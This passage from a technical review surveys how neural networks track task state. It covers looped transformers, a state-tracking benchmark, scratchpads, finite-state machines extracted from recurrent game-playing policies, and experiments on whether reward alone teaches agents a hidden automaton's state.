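| 1 | single token | none | 90.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | single token | absolute | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
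| 1 | several tokens | absolute | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | several tokens | none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 (wider) | single token | none | 99.4 | 35.1 | 0.2 |

The last of the one-layer networks did not learn the training task. The other three solved it perfectly and differed only on longer inputs, where the differences were large. When a swap is written as several tokens, the network must work out which people are paired before it can apply the swap. Absolute position encodings also tie what it learns to positions in the training strings.

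Looping itself made a clear difference. On cases with 11 to 19 swaps, the one-layer loop got 90.6 per cent right, while an ordinary seven-layer transformer that used about as much computation in training got 28.1 per cent. A much larger ordinary transformer with 12 layers got 38.1 per cent of those cases right and scored zero on 20 to 40 swaps.

Some position information may help deeper loops. With six layers in the loop, a position encoding that alternated between two values for successive swaps raised the score on inputs of 20 to 40 swaps from 19.3 to 27.3 per cent. But the three runs without any encoding ranged from 10.8 to 29.4 per cent, so the gain is uncertain. An encoding that repeated every five swaps cut the score to 2.9 per cent.

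Beyond 40 swaps, every network fell to chance. Running the loop 25 per cent longer raised one network's score on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0 to 29.4 per cent. Running it three times as long helped less, and neither change helped on the longest inputs. These results suggest that the network does not perform exactly one swap per pass. Unlike a recurrent network, a looped transformer processes the whole input on every pass and can still learn some other parallel method.

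### Four levels of state tracking in language models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares architectures on a wider range of tasks. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a list of variable assignments and must give the variables' final values. The tasks come in four levels, each of which includes the automata of the level before.

At the first level, called r-trivial, a variable never changes once it has a value. The coffee machine belongs here because it never returns to an earlier stage. At the aperiodic level, a new value can replace an old one, as in the robot's memory. At the solvable level, an amount can be added to a variable's current value, and the count restarts after a maximum. Parity is the simplest case. At the general level, variables can also swap values, as in tracking the order of five objects.

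The researchers first trained models with 275 million parameters on these tasks with 8 to 256 assignments, and tested them with up to 64,000. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network related to those in the section on recurrent networks. They then tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

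| Level | Trained transformers | Trained Gated DeltaNet | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | fail on longer inputs | perfect on longer inputs | strong |
| aperiodic | fail on longer inputs | perfect on longer inputs | strong |
| solvable | fail on longer inputs | perfect on longer inputs | fall to chance on long inputs |
| general | do not fully learn the task | learns it, generalizes partly | fall to chance on long inputs |

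The commercial models fell to chance accuracy at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Smaller open models did worse. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a transformer and the other a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet, solved only about 90 per cent of the aperiodic problems, and fewer on longer inputs. They were at chance on general problems at every length. Pretrained models also did much worse on the same assignments when they were worded as spreadsheet instructions than when they followed the format of a familiar memory test.

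The transformers' failure at the first level is hard to reconcile with the theory, because every r-trivial task has a C-RASP program. Transformers without position encodings began to fail just beyond the training length, while those with a common relative encoding worked up to about ten times that length. The theory guarantees success only for an idealized learner with long enough training inputs, and Yang and colleagues reported selected runs on much smaller tasks. The existence of a C-RASP program therefore seems to be better evidence that transformers can generalize on a task than that any given transformer will.

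Gated DeltaNet did better than the theory suggested. Its original version lacks the negative eigenvalues that parity requires in exact arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, however, and rounding can supply the missing nonlinearity. The paper constructs a network with the update

$$A = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the computer rounds every product to the nearest 25th, this matrix turns (9, 8)/25 into (10, 7)/25 and then back into (9, 8)/25, so the two vectors can stand for "even" and "odd". This shows that rounding makes it possible to track parity, but not that the trained networks use rounding this way. On general tasks, the original version failed just beyond the training length, while the version that allows negative eigenvalues worked up to about ten times that length.

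Sensitivity is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. Its median was 0.08 for problems on the first two levels and about 0.75 for problems on the harder levels. Samples of ordinary Python code clustered at both very low and very high sensitivity, so understanding code seems to require the kind of tracking the harder levels need as well as the kind the easier levels need.

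### Writing the state down

A transformer can also compute the states step by step if it writes each one down. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that alternate between input symbols and states. For parity, the input 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes "1, odd, 1, even, 0, even, 1, odd". The training sequences contain the correct states, but at test time the network writes the states itself and reads them back. This record is called a scratchpad, and the reasoning that language models write before an answer can serve the same purpose.

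With a scratchpad, the network needs only the last written state and the next symbol to find the new state. But it can still ignore what it has written and count all the 1s as before, and the scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings. The scratchpad worked once Liu and colleagues added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. The state and symbol the network needs are always close by, whereas counting requires attention to the whole string.

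With both a scratchpad and a recency bias, the transformers matched the LSTM on unusual frequencies of 1s and on longer strings. A recency bias alone should not help, because parity depends equally on every symbol. The repair gives up the shortcut's main advantage, speed, because a string of 100 symbols again takes 100 sequential steps.

Writing down the state does not protect the network from its own mistakes either. If it gets each update right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 1,000 updates without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Parity has no resets, so, as with drift in recurrent networks, one wrong update makes every later state wrong until a second error cancels the first. The commercial models in StateBench can reason in text, yet they still lost track on long inputs.

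Liu and colleagues describe text generation in general as a special case of this method. A language model runs its fixed number of layers once for each token it produces, and the text so far serves as the state for the next run. The task state is then partly in the transcript and partly in the activations that read and update it. A probe applied only while the model reads the next symbol may miss the state, even though the word "carrying" records it a few tokens earlier.

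The transcript also allows a simple test of whether the model uses the state it writes down. In the coffee task, an experimenter can change the last written state from "carrying" to "no coffee", leave the earlier events as they were and let the model continue. If it now heads for the coffee machine, it uses the written state. If it still heads for the office, it has probably worked out the state again from the events without relying on the written one.

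## State machines extracted from trained game-playing policies

Most of the networks described so far learned from labelled sequences, and the experimenters knew which automaton to look for. A policy trained by reward in a video game gets no such labels, and training a probe for the task state of *Pong* requires first deciding what the states are. Researchers can instead extract a finite-state machine from the policy and then see what its states correspond to.

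### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite machine

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced a method for extracting state machines from trained recurrent policies. At each step, a recurrent policy converts the screen into a vector of features $f_t$, chooses an action from its hidden state $h_t$ and computes the next hidden state, $h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$. The method replaces $f_t$ and $h_t$ with codes from a finite set.

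1. Run the trained policy and record its features and hidden states. For Atari games, some of the actions are random, so that the recordings cover more situations.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a middle layer. Here the middle layer rounds each of its values to −1, 0 or 1, which gives a discrete code.
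3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that features and hidden states pass through the codes before the policy uses them.
4. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the altered network to match the original policy's action probabilities.
5. Run the altered network and record which hidden-state code follows each combination of hidden-state code and observation code. This gives a transition table with one action per state.
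6. Minimize the machine by merging states, and then observations, that the table gives no reason to keep apart.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so training computes gradients as if rounding passed its input through unchanged. The function $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$ produces the values before rounding. It is flat around zero, which makes the code 0 easier to learn than it would be with an ordinary tanh.

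The older methods for language recognizers produce an automaton separate from the network. In this method, the altered network itself runs on the discrete codes, but it is a different network from the original, and only their similar behaviour connects the two.

### Tests on known machines

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they already knew the smallest state machine. In one family, the environment moves between four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that fits the current mode. In the version called Amnesia, the current observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations are uninformative and the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps. Tracker requires both observation and counting. The networks learned these tasks by imitating optimal actions rather than from reward.

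The researchers tried four combinations of code sizes on each version. In 11 of the 12 cases, the method found the smallest machine, which has 4 states for Amnesia and 10 for each of the other two. In the remaining case, it found a machine for Tracker with 50 states instead of 10 that was 98 per cent accurate.

They also used seven standard test languages, the Tomita grammars, and recovered the known machine for five of them with either of two code sizes. The machines for the remaining two are the only permutation automata in the set. One accepts strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s are both even. The method found its four states with the larger code but 115 states with the smaller one. The other accepts strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. It needs three states, but the method found 11 or 12. The original network for that language was only 99 per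 cent accurate.

### Atari policies with a handful of states

The Atari policies learned from reward. The table shows the scores of the original policy and the extracted machine for the smallest code sizes tested. Minimization did not change any machine's score.

| Game | Policy's score | Machine's score | States before minimization | States after | Distinct observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
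| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

The codes for hidden states had 64 values, which allows about $3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, but the *Pong* policy used only 380 of them. The machines for *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* lost points because the autoencoders reproduced rare situations poorly. In *Breakout*, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the machine never did, and the game timed out.

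With the other code sizes, the *Pong* machine had only three states, one for each action. In the machine that Koul and colleagues examined, each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the action depended only on the current observation. They concluded that the policy was purely reactive.

In *Bowling* and *Freeway*, by contrast, the machines treated all observations alike, so their actions depended only on the time step. Such policies are called open-loop. The *Freeway* machine always moved up, while the *Bowling* machine played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell that the *Bowling* policy is open-loop by watching it play.

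### What minimization can hide

Two of the same researchers and new colleagues later found, however, that minimized machines were hard to interpret because single states combined very different moments of a game (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*). In *Ms. Pac-Man*, one state covered an early frame with plenty of food left, a frame with a ghost close by and a frame near the end of the game.

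This happens because the transition table has blank entries. It contains only the combinations of state and observation that occurred, and a minimization algorithm for incomplete tables may fill the blanks in whatever way merges the most states. Suppose a policy repeats the actions "up, up, down" regardless of what is on the screen. Its machine has three states, and in a game that repeats exactly, each state always occurs with the same screen.

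| State | Action | Observation that follows | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | *a* | 2 |
| 2 | up | *b* | 3 |
| 3 | down | *c* | 1 |

States 1 and 2 have the same action and no conflicting entries, so the algorithm can merge them. The resulting machine has one state for "up" and one for "down". It goes to "up" after *a* or *c* and to "down" after *b*, so it appears to react to the screen and need no memory. But merging the three observations instead, and keeping the three states, gives a machine that appears to count steps and ignore the screen. Both machines reproduce the recorded play perfectly.

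Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the unminimized machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by drawing a long unbranched chain of states as a single arrow. The remaining states were mainly decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

They then tested whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point, they removed the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they left the branch out. The table shows results for the smaller of two code sizes.

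| Task | Original states | Original decision points | Decision points after pruning | Minimized states | Minimized decision points | Score: original / pruned / minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 3,060 / 3,060 / 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1,820 / 1,820 / 1,820 |
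| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −77.1 / −80.7 / −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 | 180.4 / 172.2 / 165 |

In *Pong* and *Boxing*, minimization created decision points that the original machine did not have, as in the small example. The supposedly reactive *Pong* policy could also be described as open-loop. With the larger code size, the simplified *Pong* diagram had one decision point, which the machine reached once per round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and removing the choice did not lower the score.

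In all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues tested, the extracted machine could play a fixed sequence of actions without losing points. The same was true for policies trained with R2D2, a newer learning algorithm. The three control tasks, which involve chance, gave different results. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the two remaining decision points determine when to switch between pushing left and pushing right. One switches when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, nearly all the decision points remained.

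Pruning shows that the score in these Atari games did not depend on the observations, but the original networks may still have used them. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game can be played with a fixed sequence of actions. A game that repeats exactly also gives little evidence of how the policy would respond to a different screen, so even a policy that uses the ball's position could produce a machine without decision points.

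Adding randomness to the games would help settle this. When the researchers tried it, the state machines became large, and different episodes mostly used different states. The researchers could not tell whether their method had failed or the policies had memorized many separate sequences.

### Comparing two machines by simulation

If the best way to act is known, researchers can compare a trained network with it directly, without first reducing the network to a small state machine. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison on 14 tasks in which an agent must learn something new in each episode. The agent makes predictions in ten of the tasks, and in the other four it earns rewards by choosing between two levers with unknown payoffs.

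In the simplest task, the agent predicts the flips of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of that chance is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best use of its evidence, therefore needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. After 20 flips, there are more than a million possible histories but only 21 states.

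Mikulik and colleagues treat both the network and the optimal agent as state machines. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ turns each state of $N$ into a state of $M$ such that

$$\phi(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, \phi(s)) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, \phi(s)).$$

Here $g$ gives the next state and $f$ the output for input $x$ and state $s$. The first condition is the transition test from the methods section, applied to whole machines. Two machines are equivalent if each simulates the other. Because the networks' states are continuous, the researchers trained a small neural network to approximate $\phi$ and measured the errors in states and outputs.

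The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. The optimal agents simulated the networks well, but simulation in the other direction was often inaccurate, likely because the networks distinguish histories that the optimal agent treats alike. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads", but a network may have a different hidden vector after each, and no function can map that one state to both vectors. Training rewards good predictions and actions but does not favour the smallest possible memory.

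The direction that worked resembles probing and has the same weakness. In the lever tasks, state errors were often no larger for untrained networks than for trained ones. A large random recurrent network probably gives nearly every history its own hidden vector, and a flexible $\phi$ can compute the counts from that vector.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on a wider range of tasks. It compares agents trained only by reward with agents whose memory learned by predicting the next observation and reward. Both kinds came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the predictive agents' states were closer to the optimal agent's.

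The difference also affected behaviour when the task changed. In one task, the agent gives up points to get unreliable clues about which of two doors hides a tiger. The agents trained with clues that were right 70 per cent of the time, then faced clues that were right 80 per cent of the time. The predictive agents averaged −15.9 points after the change, and the reward-only agents averaged −25.6.

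### Newer extraction methods

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract finite machines from recurrent policies so that they can calculate expected reward exactly. Nobody can do this for a recurrent policy in general, but a model checker can do it for a finite machine in a known environment. They train a recurrent policy with reinforcement learning, record its choices and fit a machine to them. Their main method lets the user set the number of memory states. Koul and colleagues' codes don't allow this, because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length.

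In a maze task, the original policies averaged 8.86 points. An automaton-learning algorithm, Alergia, produced machines with 20 memory states on average and a score of 8.52. The researchers' own method produced machines with 3 states and a score of 8.54. Since machines of such different sizes imitate the same policies equally well, the number of states says little about how the networks organize their memory. (The machines also see the current observation, so they need to store only what it leaves out.)

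A machine with only a few states cannot always match the policy it imitates. On a harder problem, in which one machine had to work in thousands of variants of an environment, the gap between the policy and the machine grew as the policy improved. The gap disappeared when the imitating network could use continuous memory, so the limit on states caused the gap.

The extraction method alone can determine the number of states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds machines from records of language-model agents and merges all moments that follow the same type of action or message. The number of states is therefore always the number of types plus one, which gave 7 to 43 states on twelve datasets. On one benchmark, a single machine could replay the records of four language models without meeting a forbidden step. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence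 that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. These machines are useful for predicting failures, but their state depends only on the latest type of action or message, so they cannot represent whether an agent fetched the coffee several moves ago.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the query method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. The extracted machine matches a transformer's computation less closely than a recurrent network's, because a transformer has no step-by-step update corresponding to the machine's transitions. The transformer's forward pass corresponds to the machine's whole run from the first symbol to the current state.

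The strongest recent result comes from a setting where the correct machine is known. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to imitate experts that move over a grid, reading and writing symbols. The controllers saw the experts' observations and actions but not their internal states. A controller trained on 25 examples of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, could add numbers of 5,000 digits. They then extracted discrete machines from the controllers and proved that these machines always act as the experts do. The proof for the neural controllers needs extra assumptions about stability, which they support with experiments. No comparable proof is possible for an Atari policy, because there is no expert machine to compare it with.

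### When a machine's states are the task's stages

An extracted machine that reproduces a policy's behaviour shows that a finite number of states is enough to produce that behaviour. This is always true for episodes of limited length, since a machine could list the moves. A small machine is more informative, but its states need not be the stages of the task. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says, the agent acts like the machine but "is not internally behaving this way".

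Even the right number of states can be misleading in the coffee task. The smallest machine extracted from an agent that always plays the successful episode would have one state for each of the three actions.

| Cell | State of the extracted machine | Stage of the task |
|---|---|---|
| (4,6) | go left | no coffee |
| (3,6) | go right | carrying |
| (4,6) | go down | carrying |
| (4,5) | go down | carrying |

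The extracted machine and the reward machine both have three states, but not the same three. The extracted machine splits "carrying" into two states and has no "delivered" state, because the episode ends at delivery. Extraction would produce the same machine whether the agent remembers picking up the coffee or has memorized four moves.

Distinguishing these cases requires varying the episodes, for instance by making the coffee machine fail on the first visit. An agent that tracks the task should then try again, while one that has memorized its moves will walk to the office without coffee. Koul and colleagues' altered network would also make it simple to intervene, since an experimenter could replace the code for one state with the code for another and see what the agent does next. Both tests are easier to interpret when the task's automaton is known in advance, as it is in Allchin's experiments.

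## Whether reward alone teaches an agent the hidden task state

An agent trained only by reward can learn about the state of its task only by inferring it from success and failure. Allchin tests whether this is enough, using tasks built from finite automata that the agent never sees. The experimenter knows the automaton, and can therefore compute the best achievable return exactly and compare the agent's activations with the true state at every step.

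### Steering a hidden automaton

In training, each episode is a string of 4 to 32 symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability $c$, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent observes all the symbols so far, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The agent could compute the automaton's state from the symbols, but it never receives the transition rule or any indication that a state exists.

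If the agent chose every symbol, most of these tasks would be trivial, because it could produce the same accepting string every time. Because some symbols are random, it has to respond to what has happened.

Let $V(q, r)$ be the highest achievable chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Before that,

$$V(q, r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\, r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a),\, r-1).$$

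In the parity task with $c = 1/2$, the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even. If the agent controls the last step and knows the parity so far, it can always succeed. If the environment controls the last step, the chance of success is one half. So with one step left, $V = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ in either automaton state. Since both states have the same value, the earlier steps make no difference, and the best return is 0.75 for strings of any length. Random play has an expected return of 0.50. Allchin reports reward as a share of the best return, so an agent that has learned nothing and plays randomly scores 0.50/0.75 = 0.67.

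Another family of tasks treats the string as a binary number and rewards the agent if the number is divisible by $k$. For $k = 3$, each symbol doubles the current remainder and adds 0 or 1, modulo 3. With one step left, the agent can reach remainder 0 from 0 or 1 but not from 2, so it has to try to avoid remainder 2 in earlier steps. The best return on long strings is about 0.69, and random play earns a third, for a score of 0.48.

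For $k = 2$, only the last symbol matters. This task has the same number of states as parity (two), the same best return (0.75) and the same random return (0.50). But an agent can play it perfectly by choosing 0 at the last step, while parity requires the agent to keep track of every symbol.

Most of the experiments use $c = 1/2$ and a GRU, a common type of recurrent network. GRUs trained directly on the correct states learned these automata perfectly, so when an agent fails to learn the state, the cause is its training, not the size or design of its network.

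### Weak and strong learning algorithms

The first agents learned with A2C, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Probes found almost no trace of the task state in these agents. Before investigating further, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations. Either A2C was too weak, or a single reward at the end carries too little information about which actions were right. The next experiment compared A2C with a stronger algorithm, PPO, and also compared two ways of crediting actions for the final reward. One gives every action full credit, and the other gives earlier actions less.

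The table shows averages over five runs. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state, so it can be at most about one half on parity.

| Algorithm | Credit for earlier actions | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C | full | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
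| A2C | reduced | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO | full | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO | reduced | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With full credit, the A2C agents did no better than random play on parity and hardly better on divisibility by 3, so they give no evidence that an agent can succeed without the state. PPO raised reward and probe gap together, and on divisibility by 3 it came close to the best return. A single reward at the end can therefore teach an agent the state, though how well it does so varied a lot between runs. On divisibility by 3, the credit rule helped A2C and hurt PPO. Longer training helped A2C on that task but not on parity.

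### Larger counters

Allchin next increased $k$ from 2 to 11, training every agent with PPO and the same number of updates. One group learned from reward alone, while a second group also had a loss that trained it to predict the true state. The last column is the first group's probe gap divided by the second's. The scores for random play above $k = 3$ are approximate, based on Allchin's figures for each task.

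| $k$ | Random play | Reward only | Reward plus state labels | Share of state recovered from reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

(Scores slightly above 1 come from estimating reward on a limited number of episodes.)

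Agents trained on reward alone recovered less of the state as the counter grew, although the decline was not steady and individual runs differed widely. They scored well above random play even at $k = 11$. With state labels, agents earned close to the maximum reward on almost every task, so they could act well once they had the state.

The number of states does not explain how hard these tasks were to learn. PPO solved a five-state task that requires setting one bit and holding it for a long time, and a six-state task that requires reaching an accepting state and staying there. Parity was harder than either, though it has only two states.

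### Automata that never forget

Parity and the counters with odd $k$ are permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new random automata with 3 to 7 states, of which 103 are permutation automata and 50 are not. Anyone can check for the property in the transition table before training. Allchin then trained five agents on each automaton with PPO and counted the state as recovered if average probe recovery was at least 0.5.

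| Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The failure rate was 83 per cent for permutation automata and 40 per cent for the others. The difference remained after several checks. The failure rate for automata flagged as permutations stayed informative at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, and a nonlinear probe still failed on 103 of the 106 automata where the linear probe had failed. Some automata contained distinctions that don't affect the best way to play, but ignoring them changed none of the results.

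The property is a warning sign, but its absence does not guarantee success, because 20 of the automata without it also failed. Allchin had also expected permutation automata to be easier when the agent's choices have more influence on the result. That rule correctly classified all 15 original tasks, but 30 of the 38 new permutation automata that it classified as easy failed the probe.

Agents usually did poorly on the task when the probe failed to recover its state. Across the 106 automata where the probe failed, the median reward was 0.48 of the best possible, and only two reached 0.85. The probe recovered the state on 26 of the 28 automata where agents earned at least 0.85. That threshold is easier to reach on tasks where random play already does well. If the score instead measures improvement over random play, the number of automata with both a recovered state and high reward falls from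 26 to 13. Still, agents rarely had clear success when the probe failed. Such cases may be more common elsewhere, because Allchin kept only automata on which the best play clearly beats random play.

### Why early actions may get no credit

Allchin's proposed explanation is that random symbols hide the effect of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent chooses a 1 in the parity task and the environment later adds one random symbol. That symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the final parity is even half the time whatever the agent chose, and the reward carries no information about that choice.

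If the agent controls the last step, its choice there decides the outcome, but the right choice is 0 after some histories and 1 after others. An agent that does not know the parity will succeed equally often with either choice. It has to connect the reward with the parity of the whole string before either choice looks better.

To quantify the first problem, consider an action with $s$ steps still to come. Let $d$ be the difference in the chance of success between the best and worst choice at that point. For a permutation automaton with $|Q|$ states, Allchin proves that on average

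$$d \leq 2\sqrt{|Q|}\,\bigl(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\bigr)^s.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states' chances of success. For parity, $\sigma = 0$, so the last factor is $c^s$, the probability that the agent controls every remaining step. With $c = 1/2$ and ten steps to go, that is 1 in 1,024. For divisibility by 5, $\sigma$ is about 0.81, and the factor is 0.37 with ten steps to go and 0.05 with thirty. An action's learning signal is at most proportional to $d$. In a task where the agent stays in an accepting state once it reaches one, random symbols cannot undo its success, and early actions keep their full effect.

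The proof assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on the action in question or on the symbols that follow it. This is true of an agent that acts at random at the start of training, but the limit need not apply to a trained agent. In the parity task, a trained agent can remember a random symbol and choose the same symbol later, which cancels the first one's effect. To do this, it needs to remember only that symbol and doesn't need to know the overall parity. The learning signal from late actions can also improve the parts of the network that process earlier actions.

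So the bound describes an obstacle at the start of training and does not show that learning is impossible. PPO overcame that obstacle on divisibility by 3. The explanation also does not cover most of the 20 failures on other automata, where early actions still affected the reward.

### A readable state and poor control

In some agents, the probe found the task state even though returns were low. One task rewards strings that end in 1000, and its five states track how much of this pattern the latest symbols match. The probe gap was 0.62, but the agents earned only 0.41 of the best return. Allchin calls this a planning gap, as opposed to a perception gap, where the probe fails to find the state. Low reward alone doesn't show which gap an agent has, since probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65 on the nine tasks where agents fell at least a quarter short of the best return.

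The example is weaker evidence about tracking than it seems. The last four symbols determine the state, so any network that retains them would pass the probe. The best policy doesn't need the state either. It chooses 1 with four steps left and 0 at each of the last three, and the agent can see how many steps remain. The agents had therefore failed to learn a fixed sequence of choices that depends only on the number of steps left. Under this policy, each symbol comes out right with probability 3/4, so the best return is $(3/4)^4 \approx 0.32$.

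The same applies to a similar task that rewards strings ending in 101, on which Allchin tried interventions. Edits along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases across five runs, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. Three of the five runs did better than the random edits. The results were clearer for the agents described in the methods section, which were trained with an extra loss to represent the state. There is some evidence that the decoded state affects the behaviour of agents trained on reward alone, but an agent that correctly relied on the clock would not respond to these edits either.

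### Checksums and workflows

To find out whether real rules have the same structure, Allchin extracted automata from computer code and from records of business processes. One came from the checksum in product barcodes, whose last digit lets a scanner detect mistakes. It is a permutation automaton with 20 states and 10 symbols.

An agent that knows the current sum can always choose a correct last digit, so the best return at half control is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. Random play has a return of 0.10, which is 0.18 of the best return, and the trained agents also reached 0.18 of the best. Their probe gap was 0.03. A network trained on the correct states learned the automaton perfectly, though it needed 104,000 examples.

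The seven business processes included procurement, hospital billing, loan applications and traffic fines. None produced a permutation automaton, and agents learned all of them. However, five of the extracted automata had only two states, so they only roughly approximate the real workflows. Allchin also chose the checksums because they were likely to be hard. The comparison shows that permutation automata occur in practice, but it does not show how common they are.

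### Observations that reveal part of the state

Small changes to a task can make the state much easier to learn. Allchin tried two such changes on divisibility by 5. One added an action that leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can stay in a good state once it reaches one. The other added a signal that revealed information about the state at one step in ten, on average. Some agents also had a loss for predicting their next observation, which requires no knowledge of the true state.

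| Version of the task | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With a hold action | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Prediction loss, no signal | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Signal, no prediction loss | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Signal and prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

State labels gave a probe gap of about 0.47, so the signal and the prediction loss together worked as well as telling the agent the state. The signal alone accounted for most of the gain. Without the signal, the next symbol does not depend on the state, so predicting it could not help. The prediction loss mattered more on strings of 65 to 128 symbols, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

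The reward of 0.50 on the original task comes from three runs, while the five runs in the earlier table averaged 0.72. Because the results vary this much, the smaller differences here are uncertain. Permanent access to the signal also makes the task easier, since the agent no longer has to count from the beginning without help.

### A language model that starts with some of the state

A pretrained language model may hold part of the state before it receives any reward. Allchin gave Qwen2.5 models the same tasks as text, with arbitrary words in place of the symbols, and had them choose each action without writing out any reasoning. In the divisibility-by-7 task with eight-symbol strings, a probe read the state from the 3-billion-parameter model with 87 per cent accuracy before any training with reward, compared with 14 per cent by chance.

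Even models fine-tuned on the correct states recovered less of the state on longer strings. For counters with $k \geq 3$, they recovered 48 to 62 per cent of the state on strings of 8 symbols but only 13 to 25 per cent on strings of 24. Models with 14 billion parameters did about as well on the longer strings as those with 1.5 billion.

Allchin then trained the 3-billion-parameter model by reward alone on the eight-symbol task, giving it control of 80 per cent of the steps. Five of six runs reached at least 0.95 of the best return, but four of those five later collapsed to 0.13, below the 0.18 that random play achieves. In one collapsed model the probe was still 78 per cent accurate, so the model no longer acted well but still encoded the task state.

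High reward was weak evidence that an agent tracked the task state on this short task. Allchin calculated that an agent could get up to 71% of the best return by remembering only the last symbol, and up to 96% by remembering the last four. Calculating these limits for other tasks would show how high an agent must score before we can rule out that it relies only on a short memory.

### Which information survives training

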